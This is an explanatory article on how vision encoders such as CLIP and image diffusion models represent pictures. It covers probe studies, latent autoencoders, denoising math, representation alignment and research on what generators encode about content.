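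Colin and colleagues then looked for properties that went with high click scores, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. ImageNet accuracy did not correlate significantly with the click score across the six models (−0.48, p = 0.33). The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activity was in a small region (0.91, p = 0.011). People can point to a compact region more easily than to a feature that is active across half the picture, where they have to guess what the active parts have in common.

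Encoders that agreed more with people about coarse similarity, which concerns broad categories (whether a buffalo is closer to a spider or to grass, for example), had features that people could locate more easily (correlation 0.84, p = 0.036). Agreement about fine similarity, such as small distinctions between two species of butterfly, had no significant correlation with how easily people could locate the features (−0.41, p = 0.42). Colin and colleagues suggest that people recognise a feature more easily if it groups things into the broad categories they already use. The evidence is thin, because each correlation rests on six models and the coarse correlation was not significant on a second set of judgements (0.71, p = 0.11).

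### Pictures that CLIP confuses

CLIP gives nearly equal features to some pictures that people can easily tell apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. It used 150 of these pairs to build a test with simple questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

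Another test gave CLIP-type encoders two pictures and two short descriptions to match. The original CLIP matched both correctly in 19.3% of cases, and the best of the larger models did so in 39.3%. Guessing would give 25%. Scale helped mainly with colour and an object's state or condition. No model exceeded 26.7% on orientation, which captions rarely mention.

CLIP also has trouble with crowded pictures and similar shapes. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that when a picture contains more than six to eight objects, CLIP's features for it are no closer to the name of any one object than features for random noise would be. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), searches for a pentagon often returned a hexagon.

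An encoder can keep the difference between two pictures even when their features have a high cosine similarity. For example, if the features are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, but a probe that reads the second number can always tell the pictures apart. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) adds that two pictures with opposite labels may share so much other content that a high similarity is justified.

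Probes find details in CLIP's features that caption matching misses. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports a test in which a probe had to detect whether a scene contained an object with a unique combination of colour and shape, when some of the other objects shared its colour and others its shape. The probe was over 80% accurate, even among 35 objects. CLIP could not do this by comparing the pictures with captions.

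*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) found that CLIP's image encoder keeps information about left and right that CLIP fails to use when it matches pictures to captions. The test used pairs of pictures that differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another. CLIP chose the correct caption for 49.0% of the pictures, but for both pictures in only 1.9% of the pairs, so it nearly always chose the same caption for both. LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot built on the same CLIP encoder with its weights unchanged, got 93.2% of the pairs correct.

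CLIP compares captions with the summary token alone, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives the patch tokens. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary token, it got 8.7% of the pairs right, compared with 68.9% for a version trained in the same way with the patch tokens. The encoder had kept information about left and right, but it was usable only from the patch tokens.

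### Details that the language model leaves unused

A chatbot's wrong answer about a picture may therefore come from the encoder or from the language model behind it. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models, which join an encoder to a language model, with a direct readout of their encoders. On tasks such as judging depth, the full models did much worse than the readout, often close to chance. Fine-tuning the language model improved results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector between them. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap with charts. Probes read the positions of data points from three models' encoders with 100% accuracy, but were less accurate on the layers of the language models.

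Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six models, including the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, by blurring the part of a picture that a question was about. On 83 examples, probes on the models' encoders told blurred pictures from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, yet the models' answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zhang had selected examples where blurring barely affected Qwen3-VL's output, and a probe may detect blur without being able to recover the answer to the question.

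In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's image tokens record the correct answer to a question about a picture. If the question was about the colour of a car, they took the patch tokens for the car at every layer of the language model and used its output matrix to turn each token into a ranking of words. One probe used these rankings to judge whether the correct colour, such as "yellow", ranked far enough above the other colours to count as recorded. A second probe checked whether the model had located the car. Among the questions that the models got wrong, the probes showed that the answer was recorded and the object located in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

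Because a probe can be mistaken, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a minimum. They added noise to the object and counted how often the probes then failed to find the evidence:

share of errors with the evidence present ≥ 1 − (failure rate on the original pictures) / (failure rate with noise)

This assumes that the probes fail at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise partly covers it. The minimum was 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Strengthening the language model's attention to the right object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found the evidence and 12% of the others.

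These figures cover only colour, material and shape, which captions often mention, so they do not show how often an encoder drops a property such as orientation. The probes also read tokens that the language model had already processed, so they did not measure the encoder's output directly.

Part of the failure may come from how late the language model uses visual evidence. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tracked three models across twelve benchmarks. Probes could read the visual evidence in the middle layers, but that evidence had little effect on the answer until the last layers.

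Language models can also make up for a weak encoding. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) switched off parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP, so that the picture's tokens contained less information about their surroundings. The language models largely restored the lost performance.

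## How does a diffusion model represent a picture?

An image generator has to draw details that a vision encoder can lose, such as the direction a cat is facing. Most generators use two networks, trained one after the other. First, an autoencoder learns to compress pictures into short arrays called latents and to rebuild the pictures from them. Then a diffusion model learns to produce new latents, which the autoencoder's decoder turns into pictures. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) named this design latent diffusion, and the Stable Diffusion generators use it.

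### Compressing the picture

A 512 × 512 pixel picture has 786,432 colour values. A common autoencoder turns it into a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The latent is a grid laid out like the picture. Each of its 4,096 cells stands for a square of 8 × 8 pixels and holds 4 numbers in place of 192 colour values. Those 4 numbers also depend on the colours around the square.

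Compressing pictures reduces the computation a diffusion model needs. Most of the information in a digital picture is detail that people can't perceive, and a model that works directly on pixels has to process all of it. According to Rombach and colleagues, training the most powerful pixel-based models often took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and producing 50,000 pictures took about five days.

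"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" compared generators that shrank the width and height by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. It measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a classifier computes for a large set of generated pictures with those for real ones, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. Generators with little or no compression learned slowly, and the one with a factor of 32 soon stopped improving because its latents had lost too much information. After two million training steps, the generator with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the one that worked on pixels.

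The loss used to train the autoencoder determines which details the latent keeps. If the loss is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt colours, the rebuilt picture tends to be blurry. Suppose the latent records that a patch has fine stripes with values of 100 and 200, but not which stripe comes first. If the decoder draws one of the two possible patterns, it is exactly right half the time and wrong by 100 at every pixel the other half, so the average squared error is 5,000. If it paints the whole patch a flat 150, every pixel is wrong by 50, and the squared error is 2,500. The flat patch has the lower loss, though a person would find the stripes much closer to the original.

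Rombach and colleagues therefore used two further losses. The perceptual loss, LPIPS, compares a network's features for the original and rebuilt pictures instead of comparing their colours, with weights fitted to human judgements of how different two pictures look. The adversarial loss comes from another network that learns to tell patches of rebuilt pictures from patches of real ones, and it falls when that network mistakes rebuilt patches for real ones. They also added a slight penalty that keeps the latent's numbers close to a standard normal distribution. Without it, the numbers could take any scale, and the noise added later during diffusion might swamp them or barely change them. An autoencoder with this penalty is called a variational autoencoder, or VAE.

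These losses reward texture that looks right, even if it isn't the original texture. A rebuilt cat has fur of the same kind, but the hairs may lie in slightly different places. A measure called PSNR shows how far the colours move:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the root-mean-square error of the colour values, and a higher PSNR means a more exact copy. The table gives the PSNR and the corresponding e for five of Rombach and colleagues' autoencoders.

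| Width and height divided by | Total compression | PSNR | Typical error, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times | 32.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 times | 27.5 | 11 |
| 8 | 48 times | 24.2 | 16 |
| 16 | 96 times | 21.9 | 20 |
| 32 | 192 times | 20.4 | 24 |

Even for the factor of 4, Rombach and colleagues warn that the autoencoder can become a bottleneck in tasks that need exact pixels.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

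The diffusion model trains on latents of real pictures mixed with random noise. If z₀ is the clean latent and ε is an array of the same size filled with standard normal noise, the noisy latent at step t is

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, which is often step 1,000. The network, or denoiser, receives z_t and t and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction,

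L = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

averaged over many pictures, noise samples and steps.

Take a latent with only two numbers, z₀ = (1, −0.5), and noise ε = (0.5, −1). At a step where ᾱ_t is 0.64, the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, and the noisy latent is

z_t = 0.8 × (1, −0.5) + 0.6 × (0.5, −1) = (1.1, −1.0)

If the network predicts noise of (0.4, −0.8), the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Rearranging the noising formula turns the prediction into an estimate of the clean latent:

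(z_t − 0.6 × (0.4, −0.8)) / 0.8 = (1.075, −0.65)

Predicting the noise is therefore equivalent to predicting the picture, and the network can do it well only if it has learned what pictures look like.

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeats this calculation at lower and lower noise levels. One common method takes the current estimate of the clean latent and mixes it with a smaller amount of the predicted noise. In the example, moving to a level where the two factors are 0.96 and 0.28 gives

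0.96 × (1.075, −0.65) + 0.28 × (0.4, −0.8) = (1.144, −0.848)

The network then makes a new prediction from this latent. Rombach and colleagues typically used 100 to 250 such steps. The decoder runs only once, at the end.

Many recent models use a variant called flow matching, which replaces the square roots with a straight line. Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026), in *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, write it as

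z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

L = ‖v_θ(z_t, t) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

where z₁ is the noise and t runs from 0 (the clean latent) to 1 (pure noise). The network predicts the velocity z₁ − z₀, which is the direction and speed at which the latent turns into noise. With the same two-number latent and noise as before, the halfway point is (0.75, −0.75) and the velocity is (−0.5, −0.5). Subtracting half the velocity from the halfway point gives (1, −0.5), the clean latent.

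The sampler takes short steps, often about 50, and computes a new velocity after each. A single step would be enough if the network predicted the exact velocity, but many different pairs of picture and noise pass through the same halfway point, and the loss is lowest when the network predicts the average of their velocities. One long step from pure noise would therefore end in a blurred average of many pictures.

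### Inside the denoiser

The denoiser in the original latent diffusion models is a U-Net, built mainly from convolutional layers. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages, for example from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 and then 8 × 8, so each cell summarises a larger area. Its second half enlarges the grid again. Skip connections carry the output of each stage in the first half directly to the matching stage in the second, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the smallest grid.

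The user's prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder first turns the prompt into tokens. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes cross-attention at several grid sizes, where the queries come from the picture's features and the keys and values come from the text tokens. The formula is the same as in a vision transformer's attention, but each weighted average is over text tokens instead of patches. For "a cat on a sofa", a grid cell that already has faint signs of an ear may give most of its weight to "cat" and take in that token's value.

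Cross-attention alone often leaves the prompt with too little influence, so most systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance. In training, the text is sometimes missing, and the network learns to denoise with or without it. At each step of generation the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̂ = ε_without + s (ε_with − ε_without)

If one number in the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, guidance with s = 3 gives 0.5. In Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model, guidance with s = 1.5 lowered the FID from 23.3 to 12.6.

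Newer generators often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which divides the latent into patches and turns each into a token, much as a vision transformer does with a picture. With patches of 2 × 2 cells, a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 becomes 1,024 tokens, each computed from 16 numbers. *SlotDiT* (Plepi and Behnke, 2026) describes a typical block, which is a vision transformer layer that adds cross-attention to the text after the attention between patches. The noise level sets the scale and shift that each layer applies to the tokens, so the same weights can act differently on a nearly clean latent and a very noisy one. In another design, MMDiT, text and picture tokens share one attention operation, so the text tokens also take in information from the picture and change from layer to layer.

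### Several representations at once

A classifier has one representation of a photograph per layer, while a diffusion model has many more, of different kinds. In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) looked among them for a "latent space" in the older sense, a compact code that determines the whole picture and places similar pictures close together, and found that none qualified.

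| Place | What it contains | What Schaerf found |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Random numbers, drawn before generation | It affects the composition, but small changes can lead to a completely different picture |
| Text encoding | One list of numbers per token of the prompt | It strongly affects the picture, but a point between two prompts need not give a visual mixture |
| Latent | The compressed picture | It works more like a JPEG file than a map of similar pictures |
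| Denoiser's layers | Features computed from the noisy latent, the text and the noise level | They change at every step, and different layers control different aspects |

The three networks represent different things because they have different tasks. The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the image, so its latent has to record how the sofa looks but doesn't need to identify it as a sofa. A typical text encoder has already been trained on language or on captions, and the generator uses it unchanged. The denoiser has to combine the latent with the encoded text, and what its layers represent changes with the noise level because its task changes too.

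To test what the layers do, Schaerf generated two pictures in parallel and, at every step, copied one layer's features from the second picture into the first. In each model, some layers controlled the picture's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface detail, but the positions of these layers differed between models. The most important layers were late in the first half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4, around the smallest grid and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the second half in Kandinsky, another generator. A finding about "the middle layer" of one generator may therefore not apply to another.

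Researchers record a trained generator's features for an existing photograph by encoding the photograph, adding noise at a chosen level and running the denoiser once. A denoiser with 24 layers, run at 50 noise levels, would give 1,200 representations of the same photograph. Changing the prompt or the noise sample would give another 1,200.

### Layout at high noise, detail at low noise

Noise hides small details before it hides large shapes. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) explains this by frequency. In natural pictures, slow changes across the frame are much stronger than rapid ones, so the same noise hides the rapid ones first.

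For example, at ᾱ_t = 0.1, a latent value of 1 shrinks to 0.32, while the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 0.95, so a detail that fills one cell is a third as strong as the noise. But if a pale wall has the same value across a block of 64 cells, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of 8, to 0.12, which makes the wall nearly three times as strong as the noise. Generation runs from high noise to low, so the network can determine the position of the wall well before the texture of the fur.

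Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, measured which features of a picture survive different amounts of noise. They added noise to ImageNet photographs, stopping at different points in a 1,000-step process, and had a diffusion model denoise them without any label or prompt. With little noise, only details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. When the noise reached about the middle step, the animal or object itself suddenly changed.

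They confirmed this by comparing a separate classifier's features for 10,000 original photographs with its features for the new versions. As the noise increased, the similarity of the classifier's early layers, which record local detail, fell smoothly. The similarity of its category scores lasted longer, then dropped sharply near the halfway point. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports that diffusion models of language also show such a transition.

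The experiment also showed that some details can survive heavy noise, contrary to the simple account in which only the coarse layout remains. Beyond the halfway point, the original and new pictures still matched best in the classifier's early layers, because pieces of the original had survived in a picture of something else. The leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, then a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another case, the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues explain this with a model in which objects consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts. The category depends on many parts together and changes when too few remain recognisable, but a single part can persist and fit into a new object.

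Razavi and colleagues followed the process in the other direction, from noise to picture. At each step, they used features from the vision encoder DINOv2 to compare the model's current estimate with its final picture, and counted how many of 10,000 pictures had reached a similarity of 0.8. The subject and layout settled earlier in a model trained with vision-encoder features supplied to its later layers than in a model trained without them.

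### Reference pictures as tokens

A simple way to edit a photograph is to add noise to it and then remove the noise under a new prompt. As the experiment above implies, the cat can't become a dog if too little noise is added, but adding enough may also change much of the sofa.

Another approach gives the denoiser the original picture alongside the noisy latent. To fill in missing regions and sharpen small pictures, Rombach and colleagues attached the original to the noisy latent cell by cell. This works when the original and new pictures line up, but not when a user wants the same cat on the other side of the room.

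Editors built on diffusion transformers can take in the photograph as extra tokens. The autoencoder encodes it, the network cuts the latent into patches, and these reference tokens join the noisy tokens of the new picture in one sequence. Attention then lets a noisy token on the right, where the new picture should have an ear, give a large weight to the ear in the reference, even if that ear was on the left. The reference tokens stay free of noise, and the sampler updates only the tokens of the new picture. Adding 1,024 reference tokens to 1,024 new ones quadruples the number of comparisons that attention makes.

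The robot-video system of Plepi and Behnke works this way, except that its tokens stand for objects instead of patches. Given one picture of a scene and an instruction, it predicts the frames that follow. The transformer processes the tokens of the known picture together with the noisy tokens of future frames. The known picture's tokens stay unchanged while the noise is removed from the others.

In this kind of editor, the denoiser receives only the autoencoder's compressed version of the reference photograph, so its attention can't copy details that are missing from the latent.

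### Teaching the denoiser with a vision encoder

A latent from a reconstruction-trained autoencoder contains little easily readable information about what a picture shows. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict a picture's ImageNet category. The probe on Stable Diffusion's latents reached about 8% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the probe on DINOv2's features. The denoiser therefore has to learn which patterns belong to the same kind of object, which it does slowly.

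A method called REPA speeds this up with a second loss, known as representation alignment. As Razavi and colleagues describe it, a frozen vision encoder such as DINOv2 processes the clean photograph while the denoiser processes its noisy latent. A small network g converts the denoiser's tokens at an early layer into lists of the encoder's length, and training makes the two sets of lists similar, patch by patch:

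L_align = −(1/N) Σₙ cos(yₙ, g(hₙ))

N is the number of patches, yₙ is the encoder's token for patch n, and hₙ is the denoiser's. The denoiser thus learns to infer the encoder's representation of a clean input from a noisy version of it. After 400,000 training steps on ImageNet, one diffusion transformer had an FID of 7.8 with alignment, compared with 17.2 without it.

REPA discards g after training. Razavi and colleagues kept it, averaged its output into a single token and gave that token to the denoiser's later layers, which lowered the FID to 3.25 after the same number of steps. During training they supplied the token from the real encoder, but only at noise levels below t = 0.5, because g matches the encoder's features poorly at higher levels. They also found that training checkpoints with closer alignment had a lower FID. This is weak evidence that alignment lowers the FID, since both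 improve as training goes on, but the comparisons at an equal number of steps support the same conclusion.

### Replacing the autoencoder's encoder

Zheng and colleagues built a representation autoencoder, which uses a pretrained vision encoder such as DINOv2, SigLIP 2 or MAE as its first half. They keep the encoder frozen and train only a decoder to turn its patch tokens back into pixels. The loss combines absolute colour differences, LPIPS and an adversarial loss. A diffusion transformer then learns to generate the encoder's tokens.

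This design does not compress the picture. For a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, the encoder produces 256 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in all, as many as the picture has colour values. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder would produce 4,096. The extra numbers add little to the transformer's computation, which depends mainly on the number of tokens, but at first they made the tokens much harder to generate. A standard diffusion transformer had an FID of 23.1 on DINOv2's tokens and 7.1 on ordinary latents.

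Part of the problem was the transformer's width, which is how many numbers it uses internally for each token. Zheng and colleagues trained transformers to reproduce a single picture. A transformer with a width of 384 failed, and doubling its depth didn't help, but those with a width of at least 768 succeeded. The noise varies independently in all 768 directions of a token, and a layer with 384 numbers can pass on at most half of them. In theory, this keeps the average loss from falling below (768 − 384) / 768 = 0.5, and the measured loss was 0.52.

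The noise levels also needed adjusting. The more numbers describe a picture, the more of its content survives a given amount of noise, for the same reason that the pale wall outlasts the fur. Zheng and colleagues therefore shifted each level t to

t′ = αt / (1 + (α − 1)t), with α = √(m/n)

where m is 196,608 and n is 4,096, the reference size. α is then about 6.9, and a level of 0.5 becomes 0.87. This change alone reduced the FID from 23.1 to 4.8.

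Generated tokens always differ slightly from real ones, so the researchers also added noise to the tokens when training the decoder. This further improved the FID of generated pictures, to 4.3, but made the decoder slightly worse at rebuilding real ones. Adding a wide, shallow module to the transformer lowered the FID to 2.16 after 80 passes through the training data and 1.51 after 800. Guidance from a weaker version of the model lowered it to 1.13. These results are for pictures generated from ImageNet category labels, not from written prompts.

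The way the encoder arranges its information evidently matters, since the size of the tokens does not explain the gain. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same improved transformer on raw pixel patches, which also have 768 numbers each, the FID was 30.6, compared with 2.16 for DINOv2's tokens.

### The loss of fine detail

Zheng and colleagues also reported that their decoders rebuilt pictures better than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, with an FID of 0.49 for DINOv2 against 0.62. But FID compares collections of pictures, so if the rebuilt cats as a group look like real cats, the score is good even when each one has slightly the wrong shade of fur.

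The order reverses when measured by PSNR, which compares each picture with its original. *DC-SAE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a PSNR of 19.2 for the representation autoencoder and 24.1 for Stable Diffusion's, or typical errors of about 28 and 16 out of 255. The paper attributes the larger error to the training of semantic encoders, which discard much of a picture's colour statistics, texture, exact local boundaries and other fine patterns.

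*RAE-AR* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss depends on which encoder supplies the tokens. It compared five sources of latents, first for rebuilding pictures and then for generating them with an autoregressive model, which produces a picture one token at a time.

| Source of latents | PSNR of rebuilt pictures | FID of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 26.2 | 3.2 |
| VA-VAE, a VAE aligned with a vision encoder | 27.7 | 6.0 |
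| DINOv2 | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| MAE | 29.4 | 67.6 |

An encoder that allows exact rebuilding isn't necessarily good for generation. MAE, which learned by predicting the colours of hidden patches, allowed the most exact rebuilding but was the worst of the three encoders for generation. DINOv2, which comes from a line of methods that train encoders to ignore random changes of colour, was the least exact but the best for generation. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in diffusion models, where MAE's tokens gave the best rebuilt pictures and DINOv2's gave the best generated ones. Changes to the training of the autoregressive model later brought the encoders close to the ordinary VAE.

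Huang and colleagues tried to get both by training a second encoder from scratch on pixels and combining its output with that of the frozen semantic encoder. They sometimes removed the second encoder's output during training, because the decoder might otherwise have relied on it alone. At the same spatial compression as the representation autoencoder, the combination raised the PSNR from 19.2 to 27.8, but the FID of generated pictures worsened from 2.16 to 3.09.

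The second branch mattered more under stronger compression, with one token for every 32 × 32 pixels. At that level, the semantic encoder alone reached a PSNR of only about 15. A generator trained on the combined latents had an FID of 4.27, compared with 7.15 for semantic latents alone and 11.04 for pixel latents alone.

Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, asked whether DINOv2's tokens need so many numbers. It takes 594 of 768 directions to account for 95% of the variation in these tokens, compared with 21 of 588 for raw pixel patches, so shortening each token separately would save little. Neighbouring tokens, however, are much alike. A further autoencoder reduced the 256 tokens to 32 shorter ones, totalling 4,096 numbers, which is again a 48-fold compression. In preliminary results, a generator trained on these reached an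 FID of 1.85 with guidance, using about an eighth of the computation per step. Most of the 32 tokens represented one compact region of the picture each, and one represented mainly the background. The decoder still had trouble with colour and could distort it in pictures unlike those it was trained on.

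## What does an image generator know about the content of a picture?

A generator that had learned only which patches of fur look right next to each other might draw a convincing cat without having any feature for cats. Researchers have examined the denoiser to find out whether it represents more than that. In most generators, the denoiser also receives the prompt through a text encoder, so a feature for cats inside the denoiser may come from the prompt and not from anything the denoiser learned about pictures.

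### Early probes and editing directions

The earliest studies trained probes on a denoiser's features for noisy pictures, and the probes could recover how far away each part of a scene was and where an object ended and its background began. The denoisers had not been trained to predict depths or outlines. Both are probably useful for removing noise, since a network that has located the edge of a sofa can smooth the noise on either side without blurring the edge. Gabeur and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies of what generators' features contain, including work on diffusion models from 2021 onwards.

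A probe can't show that the denoiser uses the information, but an edit can. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, describe earlier work by Kwon and colleagues, who found directions in a denoiser's middle layer that change one attribute of the finished picture. If h is the list of features at that layer, the edit is

h ← h + s · d

where d is the direction for an attribute, such as smiling, and s sets the strength. The sampler then continues as usual, and the person in the picture smiles. In generators that take text, the cross-attention weights also turned out to be informative. The grid cells that give most weight to the word "cat" roughly cover the cat, and later studies used these weights for segmentation.

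Xu and colleagues tested whether a generator separates an object from its usual surroundings. In models that take a category or a prompt, they computed the directions in which changing the noisy latent altered the denoiser's features most. For the tench, a fish in ImageNet, changes in these directions altered the angler behind the fish but barely changed the fish. The generator had evidently learned anglers as part of a picture of a tench. When they removed these directions from the latents, the denoiser's features formed groups that matched the ImageNet categories better.

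### A denoiser trained without labels or text

In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) trained a small U-Net on 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet pictures to see what a network learns from denoising alone. The network worked directly on pixels and received no labels or prompts. Its middle block has 512 channels, each of which is one feature computed at every position of the grid. Averaging each channel over all positions, and then over many samples of noise, gave 512 numbers per picture.

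These numbers form a sparse code, in which a few channels account for most of the activity. Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ aᵢ)² / (d Σ aᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the average for channel i and d is the number of channels. With four channels, the averages (2, 2, 2, 2) give 64 / (4 × 16) = 1, and (8, 0, 0, 0) give 64 / (4 × 64) = 0.25. In the middle block the ratio was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, as if 100 to 150 of the 512 channels were active for each picture. The blocks before it made the averages less sparse, while the middle block and those after it made them more so. Kadkhodaie and colleagues compare this to older, hand-designed denoisers, which convert a picture into a form where the content occupies a few large numbers and the noise spreads thinly over all of them. Setting the small numbers to zero then removes most of the noise and little of the picture.

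Some channels were active for most pictures and probably record common properties such as brightness. Others, including one for dog faces, one for regular lattices and one for a bird on a branch, were active for only a few pictures. The code hardly changed direction as the noise increased. But it collapsed when there was almost no noise, because the network then only has to copy its input.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also generated new pictures that had to match the code of a given photograph. The new pictures had the photograph's overall layout and kinds of detail, but the small details were in different places. The code preserves the layout even though it averages over positions, because convolutional layers treat the borders of a picture differently from its interior, which makes deep channels depend partly on position.

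Pictures with similar codes looked alike and often had similar content, unlike pictures with similar colour values. But when an algorithm sorted the codes into clusters, the clusters only partly matched the ImageNet categories. The algorithm grouped dogs by pose rather than breed. It also grouped cars facing the same way, but separated similar cars facing different ways. Even when it started from the ImageNet categories, it moved away from them and produced clusters similar to the first ones. A denoiser, unlike a classifier, needs to record which way a cat is facing because it has to put the ears in the right place.

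### Attributes that come from the text encoder

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, November 2025) locates this knowledge in the CLIP text encoder instead. The researchers gave Stable Diffusion 1,000 one-noun prompts, such as "bear". People had rated each noun from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, including whether the thing is dangerous, is lightweight or has corners. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the layers of the text encoder, and from the denoiser's middle layer and output at each of 50 steps.

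Nearly all the probes did better than chance, including 99.74% of those on the finished latent. But the average error was lowest at the last layer of the text encoder. It was higher in the denoiser's middle layer and highest at the denoiser's output, where it rose during the early steps and then levelled off. Attributes of physical appearance were harder to predict than the others at every stage, even though the system is built to generate images. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the diffusion process learns no semantics and acts only as a visual decoder for what CLIP supplies.

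This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The ratings describe nouns, and no rater saw the generated pictures. The denoiser started from random noise and got all its information about the bear from the text encoding, so it could at best preserve or rearrange that information. The test could not detect knowledge that a denoiser applies when it receives a photograph.

The ranking of the stages also depends on the measure. Braunstein and colleagues checked whether pairs of attributes that go together in people's ratings, or are opposites, are also related in the probes' weights.

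| Stage | Probes and people agree | Related only for people | Related only for probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Denoiser's middle layer | 70.9% | 19.0% | 10.1% |
| Denoiser's output | 75.8% | 4.0% | 20.2% |

The paper emphasizes the last column, which shows that the denoiser's output blurs together attributes that people distinguish. But total agreement with people is highest at the output, and by this measure the text encoder is the least human-like of the three.

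### Why both findings can hold

The two studies tested different models on different kinds of knowledge. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a code for visual organisation, such as pose, layout and texture, in a network that never received text. Braunstein and colleagues asked about facts such as whether bears are dangerous. A text encoder can learn such facts from captions, but they are of little use for denoising. A generator can have its own code for how things look and still depend on the text encoder for much of what people know about them. The clusters that cut across ImageNet categories fit this account. Braunstein and colleagues left testing denoisers without text for later work because no set of pictures had the attribute ratings they needed.

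Later evidence shows that a large denoiser can also recover the subject of a scene from the picture alone. In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) studied two video generators, Google's Veo 3 and the openly available Wan 2.2. They fed in existing videos with noise added, always with the prompt "A video of a scene", so the text gave no clue to the content. Using an empty prompt instead made no significant difference.

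For each of 1,024 videos, researchers listed the ten most similar videos according to the denoiser's features and the ten most similar according to a language model's features for the captions. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, which would be about 1% by chance. Both generators scored well above an older one, and both did best when the noise level was 60% of the maximum. The denoiser never received the captions of these videos, so the similarities in its features must have come from the pictures. However, both generators were trained on captioned videos, so language may still have shaped their features. A comparable test on a large generator trained without text would show how much the score depends on training with captions.

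### Pictures of single features

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) computed pictures that each maximise one feature of Stable Diffusion 1.5, rather than probing for a chosen property. They started from a latent, adjusted it over 100 steps using the gradient of the feature's value, and decoded it into a picture. Because a feature can behave differently early and late in generation, they made a separate picture for each of up to three noise levels at which the feature was most often active.

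Maximising a single channel usually produced pictures that were hard to interpret, such as a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, fur and feathers. Maximising features from a sparse autoencoder gave clearer results, including roses, cables, waterfall foam and a human figure. The most surprising feature was one for composition, which produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training pictures that activated it most shared an arrangement along that diagonal, but no object or texture. The shared arrangement would have been hard to notice from those pictures alone.

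Some of this clarity may come from the method. Szokalski and Modrzejewski began each optimisation from a picture generated with the same feature turned up, and without that start they got only noise. They also chose the settings by eye. One feature produced a muddy texture like a crowd at one setting and cables at another, and the training pictures that raised this feature did contain cables. The diagonal feature reached 10.6 in the computed pictures, but its maximum in normal use was 3 to 4, so the denoiser does not ordinarily process pictures like these.

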